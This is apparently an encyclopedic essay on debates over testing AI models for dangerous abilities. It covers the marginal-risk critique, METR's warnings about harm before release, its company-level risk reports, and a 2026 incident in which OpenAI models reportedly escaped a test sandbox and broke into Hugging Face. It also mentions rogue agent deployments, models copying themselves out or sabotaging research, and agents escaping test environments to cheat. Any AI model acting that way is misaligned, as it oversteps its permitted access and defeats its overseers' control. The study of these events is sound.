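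A test of the whole operation could detect both the small effect and the large one, while a test of the writing would detect only the small one. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted tests of the whole operation, which would show whether AI could automate a complete attack, from researching the victim to hiding the evidence. Kinniment and colleagues had tried something similar in 2023 when they told agents to obtain a student's login by email. Their test included a purpose and a target but not the university's defences.

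### Replies to the argument

**Some abilities are dangerous almost anywhere.** This reply denies the first premise for certain abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted a few exceptions, such as the ability to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Supporters of dangerous-capability evaluations would add the ability to guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus, because one successful user could cause a catastrophe.

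Narayanan and Kapoor answered that information about pathogens was already online, and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cells and spreading the pathogen. The Active Site trial has since partly supported both sides. Beginners found growing cells easier than Narayanan and Kapoor had assumed, but models helped them much less than quiz scores had suggested, as the two would have expected.

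Hacking is a harder case for the critics now than it was in early 2024, when Narayanan and Kapoor reported that the ability of openly released models to find software flaws automatically added little risk. By July 2026, Anthropic's strongest models could take full control of a browser's code engine. The harm still depends on who has the model, since defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws. Anthropic relied on this when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to partners working on cyber defence.

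One reply denies the objection's second premise and holds that testers can build the context into the test. Shevlane and colleagues assumed a malicious user from the start, Karnofsky specified the attacker's education, money and time, and uplift trials have real people use the model. But an assumed user may not resemble a real one, and assuming the worst can make any useful tool look dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "the answer is always yes" to whether a model can be misused.

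They preferred to ask about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. They therefore approved of OpenAI's 2024 biology trial for comparing GPT-4 with the internet, but criticised it for testing a few hours of research when an attacker would also need a laboratory, chemicals and equipment. The 2025 laboratory trial partly addressed this criticism because its participants did practical work, but their laboratory was already equipped.

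One reply accepts both of the objection's premises but rejects the conclusion that model tests cannot settle the matter. A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, and it cannot know who will use them or what defences will exist in three years. It therefore has to decide whether to publish based on what the model could do for the most dangerous plausible user. Since users can remove a model's training to refuse, a test of its full ability without safeguards comes closest to measuring this.

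Narayanan and Kapoor drew almost the opposite lesson, arguing that if defences have to be outside the model anyway, publishing the weights may make less difference than people think. They conceded that a company that keeps its weights can watch for misuse, suspend accounts and help to prosecute offenders. Their position is strongest for phishing, where email filters work on messages from any source, and weaker for threats that society has no comparable way to filter.

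**Ability is an early signal.** On this reply, the whole argument is right, but it doesn't make model tests the wrong ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommended red teaming for early warning, so that people could prepare defences before attackers gained an ability. Weidinger and colleagues also treated capability tests as early indicators of harm.

If testers can establish that a model is unable to do something, it is unable to do it for any user or against any defence, so the context hardly matters. But when a model has the ability, the danger depends on everything the test left out. Most models failed in 2023 and 2024, so testers could often ignore the context. Now that models pass, the critics' argument is much harder to avoid.

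A related disagreement was more about defences than tests. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, argued that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding product or the conditions of use, and that blanket statements for or against either do not help. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed exceptions, so their position is closer to his than the titles suggest. Developers have since combined refusal training with classifiers outside the model.

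### Danger before release

The critics had mostly considered what happens once the public can use a model. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* extended the concern to the period before that. It objected to policies that concentrate on testing a model just before release, and its criticism included METR's own past work.

Testing before sale makes sense for cars, toys and medical devices, because the main danger is to the buyer. METR described three ways in which an AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside a company:

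- Someone steals the model and uses it to do harm.
- Employees misuse it for their own purposes.
- The model pursues goals its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems.

A developer can end some of these risks by withdrawing the model from use, but not the risk of theft, because someone can steal the weights once they exist. METR pointed out that society already requires strict security from laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, long before they have any product.

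People worried about advanced AI had already criticized the comparison with consumer products. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) complained that many proposed policies did not confront the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely.

METR still thought testing before release was necessary. It asked developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier, before staff use a model widely at the latest, and to avoid building models that their safeguards could not handle. It also wanted developers to secure the weights, monitor AI agents inside the company, publish their rules for such decisions and protect employees who report violations.

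### Assessing a company instead of a model

By November 2025 METR planned to assess the risk of losing control of AI for "each company as an entity", as it wrote in a progress report, and then combine the results into a public judgement about the whole industry. It ran a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026 and published the Frontier Risk Report in May.

| | Usual test before release | METR's pilot |
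|---|---|---|
| What testers assess | One model | A company's use of AI agents |
| When | Shortly before release | At intervals, whether or not a release is due |
| Evidence | Mainly results on tasks | Results on tasks, company information on internal use and monitoring, reports of incidents, public research |
| Main question | Does the model have a dangerous ability? | Could agents inside the company cause serious harm now? |

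Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what unpublished information METR could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

METR investigated whether a "rogue deployment" was possible, meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means covers the abilities that ordinary evaluations measure, and motive is close to propensity. Opportunity depends on the company's safeguards, so a model with the same abilities could be more dangerous at a careless company than at a careful one. METR therefore built the critics' first premise into its assessment.

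METR described periodic assessment as a much more promising way to judge risks from misaligned models than assessing a single model when it is released. But periodic assessment covers only part of what the critics wanted, because its scope doesn't include a fraudster who uses a released model to write emails.

The terms also gave the companies a lot of control. Any of them could have withdrawn from the pilot without the public knowing, and each could remove or anonymise unpublished information about itself. METR reported removals in the text only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It wrote that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that it had sometimes omitted an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment. The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements.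 However, METR said the pilot was not meant to provide robust accountability.

A second exercise followed from August to October 2026, and METR says that five companies, including Amazon, have now piloted its risk assessments. METR proposes to study how each company's models misbehave in practice, whether the company's agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

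### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a test of dangerous abilities did harm. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped this isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had kept for internal use. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported OpenAI's explanation that the models were trying to solve the test problem.

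Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. No customer had misused a product, and the main model was not on the market, so this was the kind of pre-release danger that METR had warned about 18 months earlier.

The incident also supports the critics. OpenAI had deliberately tested the models with reduced safeguards, as testers often do. But the better testers draw out a model's hacking ability, the more securely they have to contain the model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, the models were much more dangerous in the laboratory than they would have been in a product. However, OpenAI made that judgement about its own products, after it knew what to look for.

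The model's ability mattered too. The agents of 2023, which struggled to scroll down a web page, could not have done this in any environment. An accurate early test of the new model's hacking ability would have been a reason to contain it better. But in this case the testing itself was the dangerous activity, so developers have to decide on containment using forecasts and the results of earlier models.

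Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then examined how the agents had behaved and reasoned (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). According to The Decoder, METR has called for independently led investigations after every serious incident of this kind, and says that Anthropic has disclosed agents escaping isolated test environments to cheat on tasks.

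OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised stricter isolation, less internet access, tighter control of the weights and more monitoring of models' written reasoning. These measures concern the models' surroundings, but OpenAI also promised stricter requirements for how the models themselves behave throughout their development.

The incident also raised the question of responsibility. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor had found it hard to say who should pay when a user misuses a general-purpose tool, but in this case there was no such user to share the blame. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that an advocacy group had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking a court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without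 merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious. At the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked why developers should not pay for the damage their systems cause.

### What the two camps still dispute

Few people on either side now defend judging risk from the model alone. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) focuses on outside factors, such as the deployment setting, because researchers understand too little about how a model's capabilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. The critics themselves had asked for better capability tests to provide early warning.

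They still differ on which surroundings matter. METR studies what could happen inside a few companies and asks whether people could lose control of AI. Weidinger and colleagues also wanted to measure effects on jobs, public trust, the environment and how fairly benefits are shared. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the people affected by AI to help design the tests. A company could do well in METR's assessment while its products misled millions of users, and a study of those users would not reveal that the company's next model was easy to steal.

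People also disagree about who should judge. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted regulators with legal powers, because companies could choose which tests to run and who got access. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. METR's access still depends on the companies' consent.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, took a position between the two. She works at METR but was writing for herself. She called the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and thought it was too early to talk of verifying companies' safety claims, since most were too vague to check. She wanted outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that scientists who do not profit from faster development could reach their own conclusions and help write common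 standards. Her view resembles the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 ranking, which put exploration well ahead of licensing.

The deepest disagreement is about whether a dangerous ability is by itself a reason to hold a model back. Narayanan and Kapoor would first ask how much risk the model adds and then strengthen defences where attacks arrive, although they admitted that this places a great burden on the rest of society. METR asked developers not to build models that their own safeguards could not contain. Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing on phishing, because email filters have improved for decades and work no matter who wrote the message. The break-in supports METR's approach, because Hugging Face had to defend itself against a model it did not know existed.
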